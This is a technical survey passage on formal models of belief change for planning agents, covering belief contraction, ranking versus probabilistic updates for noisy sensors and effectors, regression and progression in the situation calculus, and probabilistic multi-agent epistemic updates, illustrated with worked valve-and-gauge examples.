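Engesser and colleagues assume that knowledge comes only from reliable observation, and that agents keep their old opinion about anything they don't observe. An unseen change turns a lucky belief into a false one, or the reverse. Bob observes that the valve is open while he watches it. After he leaves, his belief that it is open is lucky, and that belief becomes false when Anne closes the valve. When he reads the gauge, he observes the valve again and corrects his belief. This correction changes only two entries, so Bob cannot be left with no possible worlds.

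The valve story has the structure of the Sally-Anne task, a psychological test in which children predict where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. The formalism also covers beliefs about beliefs. Suppose Bob secretly watches through a window as Anne closes the valve. Anne thinks he is not watching, so she wrongly concludes that he now has a false belief. If she notices him at the window, a shared observation corrects her belief.

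These assumptions rule out a noisy gauge, because an agent knows whatever it observes. Beliefs can be nested only two deep, and the records cover single facts, so Bob cannot believe that one of two valves is open without believing which one. Anne also cannot see that Bob is not looking without learning whether his belief is true by luck, false or absent. Engesser and colleagues accept these limits partly because they keep planning computationally as easy as classical planning.

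### Giving up a belief without adopting its opposite

Some evidence justifies only giving up a belief, not adopting its negation, which logicians call contraction. For example, if a colleague says that the valve might be closed, Bob should stop believing that it is open without coming to believe that it is closed.

Belardinelli and Zhang (2026), in *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, prove that action-priority update cannot produce it. Take two worlds, one with the valve open, which Bob finds more plausible, and one with it closed. No event model with a plausibility order, whatever its events, leads to a state equivalent to the one in which he finds both worlds equally plausible. If two events are equally plausible, the old order remains, and if one is more plausible, its worlds go on top. Neither creates a tie. (The theorem does not cover numerical ranks. Adding 1 to the rank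 of "open" would put it level with "closed".)

Belardinelli and Zhang instead return to ordinary links and add new ones through an update called contraction. If an agent believes a statement at some world, contraction on that statement adds links for the agent from that world to every world in the state where the statement is false. The agent's links from other worlds don't change. After the unseen turn, Bob's only link from u led to v. The colleague's remark adds a link from u to itself, so Bob becomes unsure. A more general version, with a second set of links in the event model, covers remarks made in private.

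The agent gives up a contradicted belief about plain facts if the state contains a world where that belief is false. It also gains no new beliefs about the world. Neither result holds for all beliefs about beliefs. For example, if the colleague says "you might be wrong in believing that the valve is open", Bob drops the belief, so he can no longer be wrong in believing it.

Without a ranking, however, contraction can remove too many beliefs. If the state also contains a far-fetched world where the valve is closed and the pump has exploded, Bob starts to doubt that the pump is intact.

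### Ranking or probability

A planner for noisy sensors also has to handle weak evidence that accumulates. Boutilier, Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief revision with unreliable observations*, object that Success is often undesirable when observations are imprecise or noisy. Delgrande, in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Noisy Sensors*, replaces the ranking with probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule after each reading. The agent collects worlds, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches a threshold, and believes what is true in all of them. Suppose a sensor is right 80 per cent of the time and the agent has no prior opinion about whether a light is on. The probability that it is on rises from 0.5 to 0.8 after one positive reading and to 0.94 after two. With a threshold of 0.9, the agent needs both readings to believe that the light is on.

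The table compares the two methods when Bob starts by believing the valve is open and then takes four readings. The ranks follow Ma and colleagues' rule. The probabilities assume an 80 per cent gauge, a prior probability of 0.1 that the valve is closed, and a threshold of 0.85.

| Reading | Ranks of open and closed | Belief by rank | Probability of closed | Belief by threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
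| none yet | 0 and 1 | open | 0.10 | open |
| "closed" | 2 and 0 | closed | 0.31 | undecided |
| "closed" | 4 and 0 | closed | 0.64 | undecided |
| "closed" | 6 and 0 | closed | 0.88 | closed |
| "open" | 0 and 2 | open | 0.64 | undecided |

If rank determines Bob's beliefs, he changes his mind after the first reading, and the fourth reading outweighs the first three. Fang and Liu's rule gives the same beliefs.

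Thresholds cause a different error. One of Delgrande's examples, adapted to the valve, gives probability 0.96 to "closed, pump off", 0.02 to "closed, pump on" and 0.01 to each world where the valve is open. With a threshold of 0.97, Bob believes that the valve is closed but has no belief about the pump. Another reading of "closed" raises the first world to about 0.975, which meets the threshold on its own, so Bob now believes that the pump is off, although the probability that it is off has risen only from 0.970 to 0.977. Delgrande prevents this by keeping any world that the agent already accepted and that agrees with the new reading.

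Delgrande shows that when readings are almost certain, probabilities order the worlds in the same way as a ranking that puts every world matching the latest reading first. When readings are completely certain, the probabilistic method becomes Shapiro and colleagues' method, including its failure when readings conflict. A ranking is therefore suitable when sensor errors are negligible compared with the agent's prior doubts, which is not true of a gauge that is 80 per cent accurate.

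A ranking requires the modeller to supply an order of worlds for each agent, and an order of events for each action as each agent sees it. Probabilities require a prior, error rates and a threshold, and the results can depend heavily on the threshold. Neither method can restore a possibility that the modeller left out. For example, a world with probability zero stays at zero whatever the gauge shows. To model Bob's surprise at an exact gauge, the modeller only needs to rank *turn* below *nothing*. If the gauge is wrong one time in five, the planner needs the error rate.

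## Giving probabilities to one agent's noisy sensors and effectors

Suppose Anne's gauge is right 90 per cent of the time. When she turns an open valve, it closes 80 per cent of the time, and she cannot feel whether it did. To plan, she has to work out how sure she will be that the valve is closed after any sequence of turns and readings. In *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque (1999) showed how to derive this from a description of the actions and their error rates.

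### Weights and likelihoods

In the situation calculus, S0 is the initial situation and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. Each fluent has a successor-state axiom, which determines its value in do(a, s) from what was true in s. For example, the valve is open in do(a, s) if and only if it was open in s and a did not close it.

In Bacchus and colleagues' account, every primitive action has exactly one result. Noise arises because the agent neither controls nor can observe which primitive action occurs. When Anne turns the valve, either *close* or *slip* occurs. When she reads the gauge, the primitive action is *read(r, v)*, where r is the reading she sees and v is the valve's actual position, which she does not see.

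The account uses four symbols:

- p(s′, s) is the weight that the agent, in situation s, gives to being in situation s′. Weights are never negative, but they need not add up to 1.
- OI(a, a′, s) means that in s the agent cannot tell action a from action a′.
- ℓ(a, s) is the likelihood of a in s, which is the probability that a is the primitive action that occurs when the agent tries an action of that kind.
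- Bel(φ, s) is the agent's degree of belief in φ. (Earlier, Bel(Anne, φ) was either true or false. Here Bel is a number, and it names no agent because there is only one.)

The degree of belief is a normalised sum of weights:

```
Bel(φ, s) =  sum of p(s′, s) over the situations s′ where φ holds
             ----------------------------------------------------
             sum of p(s′, s) over all situations s′
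```

After an action, the new weights are:

```
p(do(a′, s′), do(a, s)) = p(s′, s) × ℓ(a′, s′)
```

This applies if the agent considered s′ possible, a′ is possible in s′, and the agent cannot tell a′ from a. Otherwise the new weight is 0. The rule is like the product update, but it also gives each surviving pair of a world and an event a weight, equal to the world's weight times the event's likelihood in that world.

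Bacchus and colleagues keep the accessibility relation alongside the weights, so an agent can give a situation zero weight without knowing that it isn't the actual one.

### The valve in numbers

The modeller supplies the initial weights and, for each primitive action, its precondition, effect and likelihood, and the actions that look the same to the agent. For the valve, these are:

| Primitive action | Possible when | Likelihood | Effect | Anne cannot tell it from |
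|---|---|---|---|---|
| *close* | the valve is open | 0.8 if open, 0 if closed | closes the valve | *slip* |
| *slip* | always | 0.2 if open, 1 if closed | none | *close* |
| *read(r, v)* | v is the actual position | 0.9 if r = v, otherwise 0.1 | none | a reading of r with the valve in the other position |

The first two rows follow Bacchus and colleagues' example of a dropped object, which breaks with probability 0.8 if it is fragile and never breaks otherwise.

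Anne starts with a degree of belief of 0.5 that the valve is open. She reads "open" on the gauge, turns the valve and reads the gauge again. Each row below starts from the normalised weights of the step before it, and the last two rows give the two possible results of the second reading.

| Step | Weight of "open" | Weight of "closed" | Bel(open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reads "open" | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9 |
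| Turns the valve | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Then reads "closed" | 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.018 | 0.82 × 0.9 = 0.738 | 0.018 / 0.756 = 0.024 |
| Or reads "open" | 0.18 × 0.9 = 0.162 | 0.82 × 0.1 = 0.082 | 0.162 / 0.244 = 0.66 |

If "sure" means a degree of belief of at least 0.95, Anne is not yet sure after the turn, because her belief that the valve is closed is only 0.82. A reading of "closed" raises it to 0.976. The total weights in the last two rows are also the probabilities of the two readings, so after the turn she has about a 76 per cent chance of becoming sure with one look. If the gauge shows "open", a failed turn is about twice as likely as a wrong reading, so she should probably turn the valve again.

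Bacchus and colleagues prove that their rule gives the same result as Bayes' rule for a sensor whose reading depends only on the fluent it measures. The agent multiplies its belief in each value by the likelihood of the reading given that value, then normalises. For an effector that adds an uncertain amount to a fluent, the agent finds its new belief in a value t by multiplying the likelihood of each possible amount y by its earlier belief that the value was t − y, then summing the products.

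They illustrate both with a robot on a line, whose sensor and motor are each exact half the time and off by one unit otherwise. At one point the robot gives its most likely position a probability of 0.62. After it tries to move one unit forward and one unit back, its belief is spread over seven positions, and the highest probability is 0.33. One more sensor reading raises the highest probability to 0.58.

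Noisy actions and sensor readings can each make an agent more or less certain. If Anne turned the valve at the start, her probability that it is closed would rise from 0.5 to 0.9, because the turn probably leaves the valve closed whether it was open or closed before. A second reading of "open" leaves her less certain than she was before it.

### Getting the likelihoods right

If a second turn of the valve is as likely to work as the first, Anne could become sure that the valve is closed without a second reading. Turning it twice after the first reading would reduce her belief that it is open to 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036. But if one valve in five has rusted and never closes, the second turn achieves nothing and her belief stays at 0.18.

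To model rust, the modeller adds a fluent *rusted* with an initial probability of 0.2, and sets the likelihood of *close* on an open valve to 0 if the valve is rusted and 1 if it is not. Bacchus and colleagues let a likelihood depend on any fluent. In their own example, a robot's movement error has a standard deviation of 2.4 on a slippery floor and 0.5 elsewhere. A likelihood can also depend on earlier readings, because a situation contains the whole history.

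The likelihood must also describe the observation itself, not the fact observed. Suppose a sensor can detect a book in a room only when the light is on, and the agent starts with no opinion about the book or the light. If it detects the book, it should be certain that the light is on. Conditioning instead on "there is a book in the room" leaves the probability that the light is on at one half.

A condition in Bacchus and colleagues' appendix requires the likelihoods of actions that the agent cannot tell apart to add up to 1 in every situation. This is right for *close* and *slip* but needs correcting for sensors. For a sensor, the probabilities of the different readings at a given valve position should add up to 1, and the agent *can* tell those readings apart. Anne's gauge meets the condition only because it is equally accurate in both positions. If it were right 90 per cent of the time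 on an open valve and 80 per cent on a closed one, the likelihoods of reading "open" would be 0.9 and 0.2, which add up to 1.1. The update rule still gives the correct answer for such a gauge, so a builder can check the sums over readings instead.

### Two ways to compute later beliefs

A planner has to work out what the agent will believe after a given sequence of actions. It can rewrite this as a question about the initial situation, which is called regression, or update the stored beliefs after each action, which is called progression. The table of Anne's beliefs was an example of progression.

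To see regression at work, let b be Anne's initial belief that the valve is open, and suppose we want her belief after she reads "open", turns the valve and reads "closed". If the valve is still open, it was open at the start, the first reading was right, the turn failed and the second reading was wrong. The weight of this is b × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.018b. If the valve is now closed, there are two possible histories:

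- it was open and the turn closed it, with weight b × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648b;
- it was closed all along, with weight (1 − b) × 0.1 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.09(1 − b).

Dividing the first weight by the sum of all three gives

```
Bel(open) = 0.018b / (0.018b + 0.648b + 0.09(1 − b)) = b / (32b + 5)
```

With b = 0.5 this is 0.5/21, or 0.024, as before. The prior hardly matters here. Even if Anne had started certain that the valve was open, her belief would end at 1/37, or 0.027. This is useful because the axioms need not fix a single prior. If they state only that b lies between 0.4 and 0.6, her final belief must lie between 0.022 and 0.025.

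Belle and Levesque (2013), in *Reasoning about Probabilities in Dynamic Systems using Goal Regression*, turned this kind of rewriting into a general procedure. It removes one action at a time, starting with the last:

- The belief in φ after a physical action equals the earlier belief that φ would hold after that action.
- For the belief in φ after a reading z, take each value x that the measured fluent might have. Multiply the likelihood of z given x by the earlier belief that φ holds and the value is x, then add up the products and normalise.

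In their example, a robot's distance from a wall is equally likely to be anything from 2 to 12 units. The robot then moves 2 units away. The probability that the wall is now within 5 units equals the probability that it was within 3 units at the start, which is 0.1. If the robot's sonar then reads 8, the procedure treats that as a reading of 6 taken before the move. The procedure assumes that physical actions always work, so it covers Anne's gauge but not her turn.

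Regression leaves the initial beliefs as they are, which helps when they have a simple structure. For example, thirty independent valves need only thirty probabilities, while a table of their joint distribution has 2^30 entries, about a billion. A few actions can make initially independent variables fully correlated, and progression may then need something close to the full table. Regression also suits a planner that tests many short plans from the same starting point.

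Regression handles long histories poorly because, in the worst case, the rewritten formula grows exponentially with the number of actions (Belle 2020, *Logic, Probability and Action*). A controller that has run for a month should therefore use progression, which stores the current beliefs and updates them. In general, though, the updated beliefs need a more powerful logic than the original ones. With continuous quantities, progression is simplest when an action never maps two different values to the same one.

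Sampling can reduce the computation either method needs, but the answers are then approximate. If a Bayesian network describes the initial beliefs, a program can regress the question and then estimate the answer from samples of the network. Belle also describes a programming language that works forwards, drawing weighted samples of the initial situation and updating each one as the agent acts and senses.

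### Continuous quantities

Bacchus and colleagues' definition of belief is a sum, so it can only approximate a quantity such as distance, which can take any value in a range. Belle and Levesque (2018), in *Reasoning about Discrete and Continuous Noisy Sensors and Effectors in Dynamical Systems*, replaced the sum with an integral. It isn't obvious how to integrate over histories of actions, so they integrate over the initial values of the fluents instead:

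```
Bel(φ, do(α, S0)) = (1/γ) ∫ P(x, φ, do(α, S0)) dx
```

Here α is the sequence of actions and readings, and x lists one initial value for each fluent. P is the weight density of the history that starts from x and continues with α, or 0 if φ is false at the end of that history. The constant γ is the same integral without the condition φ. The definition requires a finite number of fluents and exactly one initial situation for each combination of their values.

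They use initial values because different starting points can lead to the same result. Suppose the robot that is 2 to 12 units from the wall moves 4 units towards it, stopping if it reaches the wall. Every starting distance from 2 to 4 becomes 0, so the robot believes with probability 0.2 that it is exactly at the wall. If it then moves back 4 units, it believes with probability 0.2 that it is exactly 4 units away. The formula handles this mixture of a continuous range and a single point without a special rule.

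When the errors follow a normal distribution, the calculation reduces to tracking a mean and a variance, as in the Kalman filter that engineers commonly use. Suppose Anne's valve can be partly open, and she believes that it is 60 per cent open, with a standard deviation of 10 points. She tries to close it by 30 points, with an error of 5. Her new mean is 30 and the variances add up to 100 + 25 = 125, so the standard deviation is now 11.2. A gauge with an error of 5 then shows 34. By the formulas that Bacchus and colleagues give, the new mean is (34 × 125 + 30 × 25)/150 = 33.3 and the variance is 125 × 25/150 = 20.8, a standard deviation of 4.6. (This ignores the fact that a valve cannot be less than 0 or more than 100 per cent open.)

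### Stating everything the agent believes

A list of an agent's beliefs does not show whether the agent has others. If the axioms state only that Anne believes "open" to degree 0.5, they do not determine whether she has an opinion about the pump. Equal weights do not express a lack of opinion either. Belle and Levesque suggest giving weight 1 to every situation where the robot's distance is 2 or 3, to avoid specifying which distance is more likely. But Bel normalises the weights, so with a finite number of situations for each distance, the robot believes each distance to degree 0.5.

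Liu and Lakemeyer (2021), in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Meta-Beliefs by Regression*, represent an agent's state of mind as a set of probability distributions. The agent believes φ to degree r only if every distribution in the set gives φ probability r. Their operator O is called "only-believing". O(open : 0.5) means that the agent believes "open" to degree 0.5 and that this is all it believes, so the set contains every distribution that gives "open" probability 0.5. These distributions give "the pump is on" every possible probability, so the agent has no particular degree of belief in it.

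Liu and Lakemeyer's logic improves on one that Belle and Lakemeyer published in 2017, which rebuilt Bacchus and colleagues' account as a modal logic. In the earlier logic, a degree of belief had to be a fixed rational number, so a modeller could not describe a family of probabilities with a formula. In some cases, an agent could know that a light was on without having looked, merely because it was on. And no state of mind could satisfy "all I believe is that my degree of belief in p is either 0.3 or 0.4". Liu and Lakemeyer fix all three problems. For certain knowledge bases, they also extend regression to noisy actions and to the agent's beliefs about its own beliefs.

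In return, they give up part of the agent's knowledge of its own beliefs. If one distribution in the set gives φ probability 0.3 and another does not, the agent does not believe φ to degree 0.3, but it does not know that it lacks this belief. This violates principle 5 from the table of principles for knowledge and belief. The principle still holds for beliefs about a group of fluents if the agent has a complete joint distribution over them.

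### Reducing belief to model counting

*Epistemic Modal Logic Meets Algebraic Model Counting* (Liu and Belle, 2026) gives a method that always terminates, for a smaller class of problems. Model counting means counting the combinations of true and false fluents that satisfy a formula. In weighted model counting, a program multiplies the fluents' probabilities within each of these combinations, then adds up the products. Algebraic model counting replaces addition and multiplication with any pair of operations that obey similar laws. For example, with "or" in place of addition and "and" in place of multiplication, the same program checks whether a formula can be true.

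The agent must only-believe a list of true-or-false fluents with independent probabilities, although Liu and Belle describe ways to encode other distributions. To find the degree of belief in φ after some actions, the method goes through every sequence of actions that the agent cannot tell apart from the one performed. It regresses φ through each sequence to get a formula about the initial state, finds that formula's weighted count, and multiplies that count by the likelihood of the sequence. The sum of these products is the degree of belief. If φ contains a belief, the method first replaces that belief with "true" or "false".

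Anne's turn fits this scheme. Suppose she only-believes "open" to degree 0.9. If *close* occurs, the valve cannot be open afterwards, so the count is 0. If *slip* occurs, it is open only if it was open before, so the count is 0.9. The result is 0 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, as before. (The likelihoods here are 0.8 and 0.2 in every situation, as the method requires. This changes nothing, because a closed valve stays closed either way.)

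The method does not cover her gauge, because it has no sensing and the likelihood of a reading depends on the valve. A builder could handle one reading outside the logic by adding a fluent *gauge errs* with probability 0.1. The weighted count is 0.45 for "the valve is open and the gauge shows open" and 0.5 for "the gauge shows open". Dividing the first by the second gives a probability of 0.9 that the valve is open when the gauge shows open.

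A program can compile the initial beliefs into a circuit and then use it to answer questions quickly. Compiling may take exponential time, but the program does it only once. The number of action sequences can still grow fast. Each turn has two possible outcomes that Anne cannot tell apart, so twenty turns give about a million sequences.

The table compares what each method covers.

| Work | Noisy sensors | Noisy effectors | Continuous quantities | Computing the answer |
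|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacchus and colleagues | yes | yes | approximated | no procedure given |
| Belle and Levesque, 2013 | yes | no | yes | regression, then ordinary probabilistic inference |
| Belle and Levesque, 2018 | yes | yes | yes | evaluating an integral |
| Liu and Lakemeyer | yes | yes | no | regression, but no algorithm can evaluate every result |
| Liu and Belle | no | yes, with fixed likelihoods | no | model counting, not yet implemented |

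All five describe a single agent, so they can determine whether Anne is sure that the valve is closed, but not whether Bob believes that she is sure.

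## Computing degrees of belief about other agents' beliefs

Suppose Anne reads her 90 per cent accurate gauge while Bob watches from across the room, where he cannot see the dial. He is unsure about the state of the valve and about how sure Anne is of it. These uncertainties are connected because her belief depends on the reading, which depends on the valve. Probabilistic dynamic epistemic logic represents this by giving each agent probabilities over worlds and over events.

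### Three probabilities in one update

In 2003 Barteld Kooi published a probabilistic logic of public announcements. In his rule, as van Benthem (2009) states it, an agent's probability for φ after hearing A is its earlier probability, given A, that φ would hold after the announcement. The timing matters when φ is about beliefs, because the announcement itself can change whether φ is true. If Anne truthfully announces "the valve is open, and Bob gives that a probability of only 0.5", the second half becomes false as soon as Bob hears her.

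As with the book and the light, conditioning on the fact alone gives the wrong answer in the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a car. The quizmaster, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 and shows that it isn't there. He had to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, but would have opened it only half the time if the car is behind door 1. The probability that the car is behind door 1 therefore stays at 1/3, whereas conditioning only on the fact that it isn't behind door 3 would give 1/2. Van Benthem's 2003 logic gives the right answer because it includes the probability of each event in each kind of world.

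A more general update, which van Benthem, Gerbrandy and Kooi gave in *Dynamic Update with Probabilities* (2008), uses three probabilities:

- the prior probability P_i(w)(w′), which agent i gives to world w′ when the actual world is w;
- the occurrence probability pre(w′, e′), which is the chance that event e′ happens in w′;
- the observation probability P_i(e)(e′), which i gives to having observed e′ when e is what happened.

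The new probabilities are the normalised products:

```
P_i′(w, e)(w′, e′) =   P_i(w)(w′) × pre(w′, e′) × P_i(e)(e′)
                      ----------------------------------------
                      the same product, summed over all pairs
```

A world w and an event e form a new world (w, e) if e has a positive probability in w, and the links combine as in the ordinary product update. For one agent, this resembles Bacchus and colleagues' rule of multiplying weights by likelihoods. With several agents, each agent has its own distribution at each world, so Bob can assign probabilities to worlds that differ in Anne's probabilities.

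The update does not change the fluents, so modeling Anne turning the valve requires the extension in *Probabilistic Epistemic Updates on Algebras* (2016), where each event also has a map that resets fluents, like the postconditions of an ordinary event model.

Regression also works for several agents. Van Benthem and colleagues prove that any statement about probabilities after an update is equivalent to one about probabilities before it. The language has to allow weighted sums of probabilities, because normalising turns a single probability into a ratio of sums.

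### Bob watches Anne read the gauge

If the valve is open, *shows-open* has an occurrence probability of 0.9 and *shows-closed* has 0.1. If it is closed, these probabilities are reversed. Anne sees the dial, so she gives the actual reading an observation probability of 1. Bob gives each reading 0.5, whichever occurs. Both initially believe to degree 0.5 that the valve is open.

| World after the reading | Bob's probability | Anne's belief in "open" |
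|---|---|---|
| open, gauge shows "open" | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.9 |
| open, gauge shows "closed" | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.1 |
| closed, gauge shows "open" | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.9 |
| closed, gauge shows "closed" | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.1 |

Bob's observation probabilities are equal, so they cancel. His belief that the valve is open stays at 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5. He also gives probability 0.5 to Anne believing "open" to degree 0.9, and 0.5 to her believing it to degree 0.1. His probabilities are the same in all four worlds, so Anne knows that he believes "open" to degree 0.5, he knows that she knows this, and so on. These four worlds are enough to determine both agents' beliefs at every depth of nesting.

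In the version without probabilities, merging reduced these four worlds to two, and the reading had no effect. Here Anne's probabilities differ between the two worlds where the valve is open, so a planner has to keep both.

If Anne looks twice and the errors are independent, Bob assigns probability 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41 to two readings of "open", which would raise her degree of belief in "open" to 0.81/0.82 = 0.988. He assigns another 0.41 to two readings of "closed", which would lower it to 0.012, and the remaining 0.18 to one of each, which would leave it at 0.5.

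Suppose instead that after Anne's first reading, Bob reads an 80 per cent gauge of his own and it shows "open". His belief that the valve is open rises to 0.8, and the probability he gives to Anne's belief being 0.9 rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Suppose also that Anne saw him look but not what he read. She then gives probability 0.74 to Bob's belief being 0.8 if her own gauge showed "open", and 0.26 if it showed "closed". Bob therefore gives probability 0.74 to Anne assigning 0.74 to his belief being 0.8, and 0.26 to her assigning 0.26 to it.

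### Partial glimpses

Unequal observation probabilities represent a hint about what another agent observed. If Anne's expression suggests that she read "open", Bob might assign 0.7 to that reading and 0.3 to the other. He then assigns probability 0.7 to Anne believing to degree 0.9 that the valve is open, and his own degree of belief that it is open rises to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

These numbers are weights of evidence that the update combines with Bob's prior beliefs, so they may differ from his final probabilities for the two readings. In van Benthem and colleagues' example, a hypochondriac reads about a disease that affects one person in 100,000. The disease makes a gland swell in 97 per cent of cases, and the gland never swells without it. He feels his gland and thinks it is 50 per cent likely to be swollen. The weights for "swollen" and "not swollen" are equal, so they cancel,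 and his probability of having the disease is still 1 in 100,000.

With weights of 0.9 for "swollen" and 0.1 for "normal", the probability that he is ill would rise to about 1 in 11,400. An older rule, Jeffrey update, takes 0.9 as the final probability that the gland is swollen. Since only the disease causes swelling, he would be about 90 per cent sure that he is ill. A builder who asks people or a classifier for such numbers needs to know whether those numbers already include the prior.

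### When Bob is sure that Anne is sure

Let "sure" again mean a degree of belief of at least 0.95. Anne turns the valve once while Bob watches, and the turn closes an open valve 80 per cent of the time. Both now believe to degree 0.9 that the valve is closed. Anne then reads her gauge, but Bob cannot see the dial. He assigns probability 0.82 to a reading of "closed", which would raise her degree of belief to 0.988, and 0.18 to a reading of "open", which would lower it back to 0.5. He therefore believes to degree 0.82 that she is sure the valve is closed.

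More readings cannot raise this to 95 per cent. If two agents start with the same prior and Anne has observed everything Bob has, his degree of belief equals the average of the degrees she may hold, weighted by his probabilities for them. Here the average is 0.82 × 0.988 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.9. If Bob gave at least 0.95 to her being at least 0.95 sure, the average would be at least 0.9025, which is more than his own 0.9. (The equality is also a useful test of an implementation. It fails when Bob reads his own gauge, because Anne has not seen that reading.)

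A second turn works better. If failures are independent, two turns in front of Bob raise both agents' degree of belief to 0.98. Bob has seen everything Anne has, so he knows that she is at 0.98, and both belief conditions of the goal hold. If Anne then checks the gauge without telling Bob the result, his confidence that she is sure falls from 1 to 0.884, because a reading of "open" has probability 0.116 and would lower her degree of belief to 0.845.

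### Thresholds and zero probabilities

Belief above a threshold does not obey principle K. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic update in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* explains why with a lottery. With a threshold of 0.95, an agent believes of each ticket in a fair 20-ticket lottery that it will lose, but also believes that one of them will win. A planning goal made up of several beliefs should therefore specify whether the threshold applies to each one or to their conjunction.

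In a 2008 logic by Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets, an agent believes only what it assigns probability 1, which removes the lottery problem. But the agent can then be certain of something false, and ordinary conditioning cannot correct the error because it would require dividing by zero.

Van Benthem and colleagues' update has the same difficulty. Suppose Anne reads the gauge behind Bob's back, and he assigns the event *nothing* an observation probability of 1. He is then certain that she is still at 0.5. If she announces that she is at 0.9, every product in his sum is zero, so the update sets all his probabilities to zero and leaves him without usable beliefs.

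Baltag and Smets avoid this by taking conditional probabilities as basic. Bob can then have a probability for "the valve is open, given that Anne looked" even if he gives "Anne looked" probability zero. A simpler remedy is for Bob to give "Anne looked" a small probability. If he gives it 0.1, he assigns probability 0.9 to Anne's degree of belief that the valve is open being 0.5, and 0.05 each to its being 0.9 and 0.1.

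### Merging equivalent beliefs

Ten readings can come in 2^10 = 1,024 sequences. If k of n readings show "open", Anne's odds that the valve is open are 9^(2k − n) to 1, whatever their order, so ten readings leave her with one of 11 degrees of belief. A planner can therefore replace 2,048 worlds with 22, one for each combination of valve position and number of "open" readings. After ten readings, Bob assigns probability 0.0015 to her belief still being 0.5, so he is almost certain that she is sure of the valve's position, while his own belief that the valve is open is still exactly 0.5.

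A planner can now merge two worlds with the same fluents and matching links only if, at both worlds, each agent assigns the same total probability to each set of equivalent worlds. Matching degrees of belief about the valve are not always enough. Van Benthem and colleagues' update preserves equivalence between worlds, so the planner can merge them before the next action without changing any later belief.

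Turning the valve makes the order of readings matter. In the single-agent example, reading "open", turning the valve and then reading "closed" left Anne's belief in "open" at 0.024. Swapping the two readings would leave it at 0.155. The planner must therefore count the readings before and after the turn separately. With five readings before the turn and five after, there are up to 36 possible beliefs instead of 11.

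A third agent can also prevent merging. Suppose Carol sees the dial only at Anne's first reading, and Anne knows this. After one "open" and one "closed", Anne's degree of belief is 0.5 in either order, but she knows that Carol's is 0.9 if "open" came first and 0.1 if "closed" did. If the planner merged the two orders, it would lose what Anne believes about Carol's belief. Ten readings now leave 2 × 10 = 20 classes, because the planner must keep the first result as well as the number of "open" results among the other nine.

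### Filtering infinitely nested beliefs

Filtering, like progression, updates stored beliefs after each action or observation. *Multi-Agent Filtering with Infinitely Nested Beliefs* (Zettlemoyer, Milch and Kaelbling, 2008) gives a method for doing this with beliefs nested to any depth. The method needs a finite set of states, and probabilities for the initial state, the effects of actions and each agent's observations.

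The method also needs a policy for each agent, which determines its actions from its beliefs, and every policy must be common knowledge. This lets Bob learn from what Anne does. If everyone knows that she raises her hand whenever her belief in "open" exceeds 0.8, then her raised hand after one reading tells Bob that she read "open", and takes him from 0.5 to 0.9. (Without a known policy, he would first have to predict how she chooses.)

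The filter keeps a set of trajectories, which are possible sequences of states and joint actions, and a set of possible histories for each agent, which record that agent's own actions and observations. Two tables connect them:

- α_j(x | h) is the probability that agent j gives to trajectory x after history h;
- β_j(h | x) is the probability that j has history h if x is what happened.

After one reading of the valve, Bob's α is 0.5 for each of the two trajectories, "open" and "closed". Anne's β for reading "open" is 0.9 if the valve is open and 0.1 if it is closed. Bob's probability that Anne believes "open" to degree 0.9 is the sum of α times β over the two trajectories, or 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. For deeper beliefs, the filter repeats the calculation with Anne's α and Bob's β, but only to the depth the policies require, so it never has to store the infinite sequence of nested beliefs.

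At each step, the filter:

1. extends every trajectory and history with the possible new actions, states and observations, and updates α and β;
2. drops sequences that all agents agree are impossible;
3. merges an agent's histories if they give the same probability to every trajectory, and adds up their β values;
4. starts afresh if the probabilities of the current states have become common knowledge;
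5. if a table is still too large, keeps only the N most probable sequences and renormalises.

Only the last step is an approximation. (The printed rule for α needs a correction. It uses the new observation to predict the next state but does not reweight the previous one, so if the valve stays put, a reading would leave Anne at 0.5. A builder should also multiply by the probability of the observation given the previous state and the actions, then normalise.)

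The merging step assumes that agents' observations are independent given the state and actions. If Carol can see the same dial reading as Anne, the modeller has to make the reading part of the state. Trajectories then include past readings, so many histories that could otherwise have been merged must stay separate.

Zettlemoyer and colleagues tested the filter on three problems. In one, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. One agent hears noisy roars and can signal left or right. The other agent cannot hear the roars but can open a door, after which the world resets. The listener cannot observe the door opening, so it has to track the other agent's beliefs to know when its old evidence no longer applies. The exact filter took a fraction of a second per step, and the time did not grow over 30 steps. These results required all three exact simplifications.

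The second problem had noisy effectors. Two robots on a 3 × 4 grid pushed one large box together and two small ones separately, and each movement failed with probability 0.1. Without the approximation, the filter could not compute beyond the fifth step. With N = 100, its estimates were close to frequencies from 10,000 simulated runs, and the amount of computation was acceptable. Errors were largest around step ten and shrank as the robots finished.

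The third was the muddy children puzzle, in which each agent sees everyone's forehead except its own and raises its hand once it is at least 80 per cent sure of being muddy. With perfect sight, the exact filter handled up to ten agents in a few seconds per step. When each observation of another's forehead was right 90 per cent of the time, it handled up to five agents with pruning. All the muddy agents still raised their hands eventually, but later on average than with perfect sight.

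The filter evaluates policies that someone has already chosen. A planner could use the filter to compare candidate policies, but would have to rerun the updates for each one, because changing Anne's policy also changes what Bob infers from her raised hand.

### First-order logics

The update and the filter work with propositions or a finite list of states. A first-order logic can also express "Bob believes that Anne has found some faulty valve, but he doesn't know which". Several such logics build on only-believing, which specifies everything an agent believes. They differ in whether they cover noise, actions or several agents.

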